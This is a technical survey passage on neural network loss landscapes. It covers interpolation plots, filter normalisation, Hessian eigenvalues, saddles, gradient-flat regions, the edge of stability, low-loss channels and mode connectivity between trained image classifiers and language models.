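In both models, the landscape improves as the number of examples per parameter rises. Large networks often have fewer examples than parameters, so the thresholds don't explain why extra neurons help. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, varied the width in a teacher-student version of phase retrieval and calculated the curvature at the random starting point. With enough data, one direction of unusual curvature there is already partly aligned with the teacher's weights, and adding student neurons reduces the amount of data needed. The calculation covers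 only the start of training, so it doesn't show where descent ends.

### What physicists still accept

In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) write that the spin-glass assumptions "remain unverified for practical architectures". They still accept that points with high loss tend to have many negative eigenvalues, and that saddles and flat directions may hinder training more than bad minima do. For trained networks, they describe a Hessian with a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero, whose shape doesn't fit the standard random-matrix law. They picture wide, connected valleys rather than isolated random minima.

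To support the role of saddles, they cite the proofs that deep linear networks have no bad minima, which don't assume a random landscape. They say the result holds only for squared loss, but Laurent and von Brecht extended it to other convex losses.

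## What do pictures of the loss landscape show, and what do they miss?

Pictures of the loss landscape plot a network's real loss, whereas random models replace it with something easier to analyse. The pictures show the loss only along a line or across a plane through parameter space, because nobody can plot a surface over a million parameters.

### The line from start to finish

The simplest picture needs a network's initial parameters θ₀ and its trained parameters θ_T. We compute the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line between them,

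θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T, for α from 0 to 1.

Training itself follows a different, curved route.

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, the loss fell smoothly along most of these lines, for networks trained on digits, photographs and text. One exception was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights (filters) all over an image. Its loss had a low barrier near the start. The other was a generative model, which had a second minimum with high loss, but SGD's path had not gone near it. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize". They also showed that the loss function (1 − vw)² produces the same kind of curve. From v = w = 0.1 to v = w = 1, its loss is nearly flat at first, then falls steadily to zero.

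The loss follows a different pattern in larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, measured the test loss along the line from the initial to the final weights for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The loss stayed near its initial value for most of the way, and for the ImageNet network none of the 100 sampled points showed a drop before the end. When the line started slightly later in training, from about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10 and about step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet, it crossed a barrier. The barrier disappeared only when the line started thousands of steps later. The smooth decline may therefore reflect the high loss at a random start more than a lack of obstacles.

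A long plateau doesn't have to indicate an obstacle either. Multiplying all the weights of a 20-layer ReLU network without biases by 0.9 shrinks its output to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size. The network's output is therefore still small nine tenths of the way along the line from near-zero weights to the trained ones. If the last layer had a bias, it would already be at 90% of its final value there. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified deep network that the biases dominate the first part of the line, which keeps the loss flat, and that the loss falls steadily over the last part.

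*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which the loss never rises along the line. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's output for an example traces a curve. If this curve ends at the target and turns by less than 90° in total, its distance from the target shrinks all the way, and so does the squared loss. In the paper's experiments, large learning rates made rises more common, as did Adam (a method that adapts the step size for each parameter) and batch normalisation (which standardises each neuron's values across a batch of examples). The loss rose somewhere along the line for 71% of the digit and clothing classifiers that SGD had trained to a loss below 0.1 with a learning rate of 1.0. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with Adam had such a rise 3.2 times as often as those trained with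 SGD.

The networks with barriers still trained without much difficulty, so a barrier on the straight line need not hinder training. Lucas and colleagues also plotted the loss along straight lines to the same trained weights from random starting points unrelated to the training run. These curves had the same shape, so we can learn little from the curve about the route that training took.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, changed one part of the training at a time, mostly for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Some of their results are:

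| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | No barrier | Better |
| Start from the top of a barrier | No barrier | Better |
| Use less training data | No barrier | Worse |
| Remove batch normalisation | No barrier | Worse |
| Keep the learning rate fixed at 0.01 | Plateau | Better |
| Increase weight decay | Plateau | Worse |

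The most striking result is in the second row. Vlaar and Frankle took runs with a loss barrier on the line between the initial and final weights, moved the network to the highest point on that line, and trained it again from there. The loss was higher than at the original start, but training was faster and the final test accuracy was better. Test accuracy also depends on how well a network generalises, so the networks that Lucas and colleagues trained to low loss despite a barrier are more direct evidence about optimisation.

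### Random directions and filter normalisation

To see the surroundings of a trained network θ*, we can choose a random direction δ and plot L(θ* + αδ), where L is the loss. With a second random direction η, we get a surface:

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).

Such plots are hard to compare because rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function the network computes. For example, the loss (1 − vw)² is much sharper at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), although vw = 1 at both points.

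Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, proposed filter normalisation to correct for this:

1. Draw a random direction d, with an independent Gaussian number for every weight.
2. Divide d into filters in the same way as the network's weights. In a fully connected layer, the weights into one neuron count as a filter.
3. Rescale each filter of d to the length of the matching filter in the network: dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ/‖dᵢⱼ‖)‖θᵢⱼ‖, for filter j of layer i.
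4. Plot the loss along d, or across the plane of two such directions.

In the two-weight example, each weight is its own filter, so a step changes both weights by the same percentage. If both increase, the loss is (1 − (1 + α)²)² at every positive point on the curve vw = 1, so the plots at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are identical. In larger networks, the correction works when a whole layer is rescaled, but only partly when a single neuron is. This is because the neuron's outgoing weights belong to several filters in the next layer, and rescaling them changes their share of each filter's length.

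Li and colleagues showed that plots without normalisation can be misleading. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples. On the line through both solutions, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although small batches gave better test accuracy in both cases. Small batches mean more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk those weights more. After filter normalisation, the difference in sharpness was much smaller, and the flatter minima had lower test error.

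The method doesn't work for every network. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the plotted loss explodes for most of the popular convolutional networks it examines, making the plots unreadable. Filter normalisation never prevented this in the affected networks, but plotting along eigenvectors of the Hessian sometimes did.

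### Depth, width and skip connections

Li and colleagues used filter-normalised planes to compare residual networks (ResNets) with 20, 56 and 110 layers. These networks have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Li and colleagues also trained copies without the skip connections.

Without skip connections, the 20-layer network had a broad region of convex contours around its minimum. The 56-layer network had large areas where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre, and the 110-layer network was even more irregular and rose steeply on all sides. With skip connections, the region near the minimum had almost the same width and shape at 20 and 110 layers. Widening the 56-layer networks, with up to eight times as many filters, also removed the visible irregularities and made the minima look flatter.

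Li and colleagues suggested that these pictures explain why some networks are easy to train. A randomly initialised network usually has a loss below 2.5. In the well-behaved landscapes, the convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training might start inside it and never reach the irregular part. In deep networks without skip connections, the convex region ends at a lower loss, and SGD failed to train a 156-layer network of this kind, which fits the suggestion. But the plotted plane is centred on the trained weights and doesn't contain the starting point, so the picture doesn't show the landscape around that point.

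### Why a saddle can look like a bowl

The curvature along a unit direction u is uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. If uᵢ is the component of u along the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, this equals

λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_N u_N².

The squares add up to 1, and for a random direction each averages 1/N. The expected curvature is therefore the average eigenvalue.

Suppose that a critical point has 1,000,000 principal directions, of which 100 have curvature −1 and the rest +0.01. The average is

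(999,900 × 0.01 − 100 × 1)/1,000,000 ≈ +0.0099.

The curvature along random directions hardly differs from this average, since its standard deviation is only about 0.000014. The point is a saddle with 100 directions that curve downwards, each a hundred times as strongly as the others curve upwards. But practically every random slice curves upwards, so the point looks like the bottom of a bowl. Filter normalisation doesn't solve this, because it only gives some filters more weight in the average.

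Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, tested how often random planes reveal a saddle that has 1,000 directions of curvature +1 and at least 800 of curvature −1. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting along the Hessian eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues instead. Software can find these eigenvectors without computing the whole Hessian, because back-propagation can multiply the Hessian by any vector.

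They applied this to two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4 for a 56-layer ResNet with 855,770 parameters. They were 1,937.5 and −109.1 for a DenseNet, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. Both networks appeared to be at a minimum in random planes and at a saddle in the Hessian plane. For the DenseNet, moving 0.2 along the downhill direction reduced the training loss by more than a factor of ten, although the test loss there was large.

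Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem and computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues across their planes. The regions that looked convex had only weak negative curvature, which for their DenseNet was less than 1% of the largest positive curvature. For Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet, the ratio is 5.6%. Negative curvature can thus be small relative to positive curvature and still allow a large reduction in loss.

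Random slices also hide flat directions. If half of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero and the other half are positive, almost every random direction combines flat and curved directions, so the loss curves upwards along it. According to *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019), random probing therefore makes an extended region of low loss look like the bottom of a circular well.

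A plot along two Hessian directions still leaves out all the others. *Landscaper* (2026) describes software that can sample the loss along more than two directions and summarise the result as a merge tree. Each branch starts at a minimum of the sampled region, and branches join at the loss level where the separate areas below that level connect. A merge tree can represent more dimensions than a surface plot, but its minima are only guaranteed to be minima within the sampled region.

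### The path of training

A random plane is also unsuitable for showing how the weights move during training. With a million parameters, the typical cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is about 0.0008, so almost none of the movement is visible. Li and colleagues instead recorded the weights after each pass through the data and subtracted the final weights θₙ, which gives the matrix

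M = [θ₀ − θₙ; …; θₙ₋₁ − θₙ].

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the two directions that account for the most variation between the rows. In the nine-layer network, these two directions accounted for 40% to 90% of that variation, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the path is nearly low-dimensional.

A random walk can look equally simple. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into smooth cosine curves. The k-th component's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k², so the first two components account for about 76% of it. A smooth path that lies mostly in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence of a simple landscape.

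### Language models and physics problems

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of language models with seven to eight billion parameters along random directions and plotted the models' benchmark scores. The scores stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. For one model and one safety benchmark, the researchers established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions keep the score unchanged at a certain small distance. Along the worst direction they found, every ability collapsed almost immediately. Random sampling would practically never find such a direction.

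The flat floor depends partly on what Chen and colleagues plotted. These benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so the score changes only when an answer switches between the two. The surface was smooth when the score was based on the probability of the answers instead. Chen and colleagues argue that the marking doesn't fully explain the floor, because the models' sentences often changed while the final answers stayed correct. Training doesn't descend this surface, though, because its slope is zero wherever the score is constant.

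Plots of the training loss show different shapes in different studies. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows valleys along random directions that widen early in training, in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) plots the loss on a single task along 100 random lines through the parameters of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and finds it very non-convex, with strong curvature of both signs. The curvature values reach about 10⁸ and may be partly numerical error. The usual way to estimate curvature from three points divides by the square of the step, so with the paper's step of 10⁻⁴, an error of 0.01 in the loss would appear as a curvature of 10⁶.

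Networks other than image classifiers can also have landscapes that look smooth. Physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labelled examples, have a reputation for difficult landscapes. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) studied a one-dimensional equation and a two-dimensional elasticity problem. They compared two losses, the squared error in the equation and the physical energy of the solution. Both often gave similar landscapes that looked smooth, well-conditioned and convex near the solution. But the researchers built the boundary conditions into the network. Many physics-informed networks enforce them through penalty terms in the loss instead, and the pictures don't show any difficulty those terms cause.

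### Counting minima from a picture

If a slice contains points with lower loss arbitrarily close to a given point, that point is not a local minimum. But a point that is a minimum within the slice may not be a minimum of the full loss, because the loss may fall in a direction outside the slice. Similarly, if a slice isn't convex, neither is the full loss, but a convex slice reveals little about the loss elsewhere.

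Counting the hollows in a slice can give the wrong number of minima. For example, the minima of (1 − vw)² with positive weights form one continuous curve, but the straight line through (1, 1) and (2, ½) meets that curve only at those two points, so a plot along the line shows two separate minima with a barrier of about 0.016 between them. In larger networks, some hollows may also be saddles, where the loss falls in a direction outside the slice.

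We can even choose a pattern of low and high loss in advance and search for a plane that shows it. Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, used gradient methods to search for planes on which a small convolutional network's loss matched a simple black-and-white image, with low loss at the black pixels and high loss at the white ones. They succeeded with every reasonably sized image they tried.

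*A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for any smooth pattern, a large enough network has a plane in its loss landscape where the loss follows that pattern. If all the first-layer weights are zero, the data no longer affect the output, and the later layers receive only the first layer's biases. By the universal approximation theorem, these layers can compute nearly any function of the biases, so we can choose their weights to make the loss follow the pattern as two of the biases vary. A second version of the proof keeps some of the first-layer weights, and the pattern then includes a point with almost the lowest possible loss. The same landscape therefore contains some planes with a single hollow and others with hundreds. Choosing planes at random avoids this deliberate selection but misses rare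 directions.

If the loss never rises along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights, and ends near the lowest possible value, then a path without a climb leads from that starting point to a good solution, even if training took another route. This has been shown only for the starting points researchers have checked, and they could have missed a rise between the points they sampled on the line.

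## Does training stop at a local minimum at all?

Most training runs end because the loss has almost stopped falling or the computing budget has run out. In either case the gradient may still be nonzero, and a point with a nonzero gradient is not a local minimum. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) kept training small networks long after the loss had levelled off. The loss still fell very slightly, the gradient was small but well above rounding error, and the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues. They concluded that the algorithm had not yet found a local minimum.

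### The curvature where training ends

At the end of training, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, a few are large and positive, and some are slightly negative. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun and colleagues (2016) found that the group near zero depends on the network's size, and the large eigenvalues on the data. They tested this on artificial data with 2 to 50 classes. In ReLU networks, the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff was within one of the number of classes. The counts for tanh networks trained by gradient descent did not match the number of classes. They also ran a test on 1,000 MNIST images, widening the hidden layer from 10 to 70 neurons. The largest eigenvalues hardly changed, so the extra parameters mostly added eigenvalues near zero.

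The formula for the Hessian explains much of this pattern. For a network with one output and n examples, the Hessian is a sum of n terms gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i, plus a part that shrinks with the errors. The sum has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has. If examples of the same class have similar gradients, only about one eigenvalue per class is large. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces the same pattern to symmetry. Slightly changing the architecture, the data distribution or the way distances between parameters are measured can produce a symmetric case whose Hessian has many exactly equal eigenvalues. In the real network the symmetry is broken, and these eigenvalues split into clusters and outliers.

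Slightly negative Hessian eigenvalues don't prove that training has stopped near a saddle. In the landscape (1 − vw)², the loss at v = w = 1.05 is about 0.01, and gradient descent from there leads to the global minimum at (1, 1). Yet the Hessian at the starting point has eigenvalues of about 4.6 and −0.2. The negative one equals −2(vw − 1), so it is zero at the minimum. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports a similar effect in a network with 6,220 parameters trained on 500 MNIST images, where the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss.

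### Searches that stop on a slope

A dedicated search might find critical points that training doesn't reach. Dauphin and colleagues ran such searches, and their results became the best-known experimental evidence against bad minima. But Frye, Simon and colleagues identified a flaw in these searches (*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, 2020).

One method of searching for critical points minimises the squared length of the gradient, ½‖∇F‖². The gradient of this quantity is H∇F, where H is the Hessian. It is zero at every critical point, but also wherever H maps a nonzero gradient to zero, so the search can stop at a point that isn't critical. Frye and colleagues call both kinds of point gradient-flat. At the non-critical ones, the gradient of the loss doesn't change, to first order, as we move along it. Newton's method can stop at these points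 too.

A simplified version of their example has one variable:

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

A function with slope x³ − 6x + 9 is flat only at x = −3. At x = √2 its second derivative is zero, and the slope has a local minimum of about 3.34. Gradient descent from x = 2 passes this point and continues to −3, but a search from x = 2 that minimises the squared slope gets stuck at x = √2.

Frye then tested how often this happens in a small network with two hidden layers that learns to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% of the searches had reached an approximate critical point, 28% had ended in a gradient-flat region that was not near one, and 58% had reached neither. The points that weren't critical still produced the curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, with more negative eigenvalues at higher losses. The approximate critical points, which did not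 produce this curve, had few negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network that outputs the average image for every input.

The searches therefore need a strict test for when a gradient counts as zero. In a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ on the squared gradient length gave the right losses and numbers of negative eigenvalues. Pennington and Bahri accepted squared lengths up to 10⁻⁶ in their 2017 study, and Dauphin and colleagues reported no cutoff. In the thesis on this work, Frye writes that both results need a caveat.

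This removes evidence that bad minima are absent, but it doesn't show that they are common. A search did find a bad local minimum in one of Frye's three test problems, an over-parameterised network trained on 50 randomly labelled images. All the networks were tiny, but Frye expects gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger networks, because a larger share of their Hessian's eigenvalues is close to zero.

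### Losses without a finite minimum

For many classifiers, the training loss has no global minimum. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Suppose the data are separable, meaning some setting of the network classifies every training example correctly. From any such setting, scaling up the last layer's weights and biases keeps lowering the loss, which never reaches zero. The loss therefore has a nonzero slope at every such setting, so none of them is a local minimum. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), describes the minimiser as being at infinity. Settings that misclassify some examples may still be bad local minima.

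The weights grow towards infinity very slowly. With one example, one weight w and a learning rate of 1, w grows roughly like log t, where t is the number of steps. It reaches about 14 after a million steps and about 28 after a trillion, while the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. On an ordinary plot, the run appears to have converged.

Weight decay creates a finite minimum, because the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from larger weights. Label smoothing also creates one, by setting the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1.

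### Minima that are too sharp

Even if a minimum exists, gradient descent may be unable to settle there. For the quadratic loss F(x) = ½ax² with a > 0, the gradient is ax, so a step with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ.

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. With a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps from side to side but approaches zero. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps x is almost 14,000 times as far from zero as it was at the start.

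If a quadratic has several parameters, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness must be below 2/η for gradient descent to converge. Most smooth losses are approximately quadratic near a minimum, so this limit applies to them too. For the loss (1 − vw)² with η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 4, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 200, although the loss is zero at both points.

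### The edge of stability

In classical theory, the learning rate η should be small enough that the sharpness is below 2/η everywhere, which guarantees that no step raises the loss. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training usually doesn't work this way. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images for every step. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

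With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 during training. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. On a quadratic, training would have diverged. Instead, the loss kept falling over the long term, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

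A sharpness that has stopped changing does not show that training has settled in a minimum, because the learning rate can also hold it steady. In one run, a learning rate of 2/200 held the sharpness at 200. Reducing the learning rate to 2/300 in the middle of the run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it stopped at the new limit of 300.

Smaller steps can avoid the edge, but training then takes many more of them. In one comparison with cross-entropy, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that kept it stable and 1,000 at a larger one. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were almost infinitely small, so staying stable throughout would require a learning rate below about 0.0009. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops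 late in training, because the loss has little curvature where predictions are confident. SGD doesn't hold the sharpness at 2/η, although the learning rate and batch size still affect the sharpness.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one explanation, proposed by Damian and colleagues, for why training at the edge doesn't diverge. It relies on the third-order term of the loss. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and S the sharpness, which depends on the other parameters. The loss then contains the term ½Sx². The gradient of this term with respect to the other parameters is ½x²∇S, so each step pushes them towards lower sharpness, and the push is stronger when the oscillation is larger. Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, progressive sharpening resumes and the cycle repeats.

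Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function and proved that gradient descent on it, started from a large region, converges to a point with sharpness just below 2/η. In such a case training does end at a minimum, but the learning rate η helps determine which one.

Instability can also speed up training. For logistic regression on separable data, Wu and colleagues describe a proof that a learning rate proportional to the number of steps T reduces the loss to roughly 1/T², after an initial phase in which the loss can rise and fall. If the steps are small enough that the loss never rises, then on some datasets it falls no faster than about 1/T. They list as an open problem which property of a loss function makes such large steps work.

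### Channels to infinity

Losses that do have finite minima can also have long, gently sloping channels that look like minima. Martinelli and colleagues found that these channels run parallel to the lines of critical points that come from duplicated neurons. In a channel, two neurons have the incoming weights w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a unit vector, and the outgoing weights

c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε).

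As ε shrinks, the incoming weights converge, while the outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The pair's combined output stays finite, because the two large contributions nearly cancel. What remains is a difference divided by a small distance, which approaches a derivative:

cφ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)φ′(w·x).

The second term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate, φ′(w·x). In general, the pair can compute this term only in the limit as ε approaches zero. If such a function fits the data best, the loss keeps falling as ε shrinks.

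The loss falls very slowly, however. The remaining loss above the limit is proportional to ε², and the outgoing weights grow like 1/ε, so the slope along the channel is proportional to ε³. When the outgoing weights become ten times as large, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. The sharpness across the channel grows like 1/ε², so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η gets stuck when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Dividing the learning rate by 100 lets the outgoing weights grow only ten times as large before this happens.

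To measure how often runs enter channels, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starts, with solvers that follow the gradient almost continuously. They counted a run as being in a channel if:

- the parameters had grown beyond a norm of 1,000;
- two neurons had almost the same incoming direction;
- more than 90% of the movement was along the channel.

They report a "substantial probability" of reaching a channel on every dataset, and a higher probability when the target function was rougher. These runs are separate from the ones that ended with exactly duplicated neurons in networks without biases.

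Losses in the channels were similar to those at finite minima, and in one example with four parameters the best possible solution lay at the end of a channel. There is no general proof that the loss keeps falling all the way to infinity, but the solvers never stopped inside a channel. A small penalty on the weights would make them stop at a finite point. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large networks too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

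### Language models in a river valley

Zhou and colleagues credit Wen and colleagues (2024) with the "river-valley" picture of language-model training, which is meant to explain why it works well to raise the learning rate, hold it constant for most of the run and then lower it. In this picture, the loss landscape is a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the sides while moving quickly downstream. Lowering the rate lets it sink towards the river, so the loss drops quickly, but the model then moves downstream more slowly.

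A two-parameter model shows the trade-off:

F(x, y) = ½ax² − sy,

where x is the position across the valley, y the position along the river, and a is much larger than s. If the gradient in x has random noise of variance σ², the bouncing adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss when η is small. Each step also moves y by ηs. Cutting η to a tenth removes nine tenths of the extra loss, but makes progress along the river ten times slower. This model has no minimum at all, yet its loss curve drops and then flattens when the learning rate falls. A flat loss curve at the end of such a schedule is therefore weak evidence that training has reached the bottom.

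Zhou and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss landscape while training language models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The sharpness was low at the random start, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, which is the opposite of progressive sharpening. This explains why practitioners start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually. When the team raised the rate over only 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. For peak learning rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak rate, but it didn't grow further at 2⁻⁷.

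Later in training, after 20,480 steps, models trained with small batches lay in wider basins, and models trained with large batches lay in deeper ones. The largest batches contained 7.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 times as many as the smallest, so models trained with them had seen 16 times as much text after the same number of steps. Small batches reduced the loss more for the same amount of text.

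Zhou and colleagues explain the result with a formula from statistical physics. If training ran long enough, the probability of finding it in a particular basin would be proportional to e^(−F/τ), with

F = L + (τ/2) log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, H is the Hessian there, and the noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. More noise gives width more weight relative to depth. As the formula predicts, dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or changing both by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different one.

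The experiment supports the claim that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, but not necessarily that it affects which basin training reaches. The river-valley model predicts the same dependence within a single valley, because σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. The formula also holds only if every eigenvalue of H is positive.

At a local minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but measurements on language models have found some. Meterez and colleagues found them in a model with 150 million parameters that they had trained on 3 billion tokens. They also rescaled the Hessian as the Adam optimiser rescales its steps. With 64 text sequences per batch, the rescaled Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and with 1,024 they were much larger. They suspect that almost-dead neurons are the cause. *Hessian Spectral Analysis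 at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, but calls the result only indicative. The researchers didn't know what the model had trained on and measured its loss on Wikipedia articles, so training may not have minimised that loss.

Late training resembles descent into a bowl, despite the negative eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues replaced their model's loss at 90% of training with a convex quadratic approximation that leaves out the negative curvature. Training on this approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least 84% of the remaining training. The same approximation failed almost immediately when they started from a checkpoint at 10% of training.

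Meterez and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size on these quadratics to see when training diverged, and concluded that most language-model training takes place at an edge of stability. With small batches, that edge depends on noise as well as average curvature, because a few batches with high curvature can throw the weights far off. Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that training reached the edge only with large batches. Meterez and colleagues think the results differ because Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate.

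### Where training does reach a minimum

Some small networks do end at local minima. In Martinelli and colleagues' experiments without biases, the runs that stayed finite ended with extremely small gradients and no negative eigenvalues. Safran and Shamir proved that some of their teacher-student runs also stopped within a tiny distance of a minimum.

For large classifiers and language models, "local minimum" is at best an approximate description of where training stops. Without weight decay or label smoothing, a classifier that fits all its training labels cannot be at a local minimum. Language models usually stop while their loss would still fall with more training. A theorem that every local minimum is global therefore doesn't directly apply to the points where these runs end, unless it also covers points with small gradients and slight negative curvature. A run that levels off at a high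 loss may be bouncing across a valley or moving along a very gentle slope, rather than stuck at a bad minimum.

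## Are separately trained solutions joined by low-loss paths?

Training runs that start from different random weights end at different points in parameter space. If each point lay in a separate basin, the loss would rise somewhere along every path between two of them. Researchers test this by looking for paths between trained networks along which the loss stays low.

### The loss barrier

Take two trained networks of the same architecture, with parameters θ_A and θ_B. The loss barrier on the straight line between them is

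B = max F((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(F(θ_A) + F(θ_B)),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. It measures how far the loss rises above the average loss of the two ends. The barrier of a curved path has the same definition, with the maximum taken over the curve. Two solutions, or modes, are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier close to zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight line does.

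In the landscape (1 − vw)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but the loss is about 4.1 halfway between them. The curve vw = 1 joins them with no barrier, and even a path of two straight pieces that meet at (3.16, 0.316) has a barrier of only 0.14. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), every path has a barrier of at least 1, because vw has to pass through zero. But reversing the signs of both weights in the second network doesn't change its function, and it makes that network identical to the first. A barrier on a straight line can disappear if the path bends or if we replace one network with an equivalent copy.

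### Curved paths between image classifiers

Two teams independently found curved low-loss paths in 2018. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two stable states of a molecule. Their version, AutoNEB, works like this:

1. Place a few points, or pivots, at equal distances on the straight line between the two networks.
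2. Move each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it doesn't slide towards one of the ends.
3. Space the pivots evenly again at every step.
4. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps, add pivots wherever the loss between two neighbours is much higher than their own losses suggest, and repeat.

Searching for a path between two trained networks takes about as much computation as training one network. Low-loss paths can be chained, so if the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.03, the combined path from A to C peaks at 0.03. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks per architecture, linked one of them to all the others, and then looked for lower-loss routes to replace the links with the highest peaks.

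For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends of the path and 0.032 at its highest point. For a 40-layer DenseNet, the figures were 0.0008 and 0.0046. The DenseNet's peak loss was almost six times the loss at the ends, but tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of about 2.3. During training, the DenseNet's loss fell below that peak only at epoch 205 of 266. Barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 at the ends to 0.298 at the peak on that dataset.

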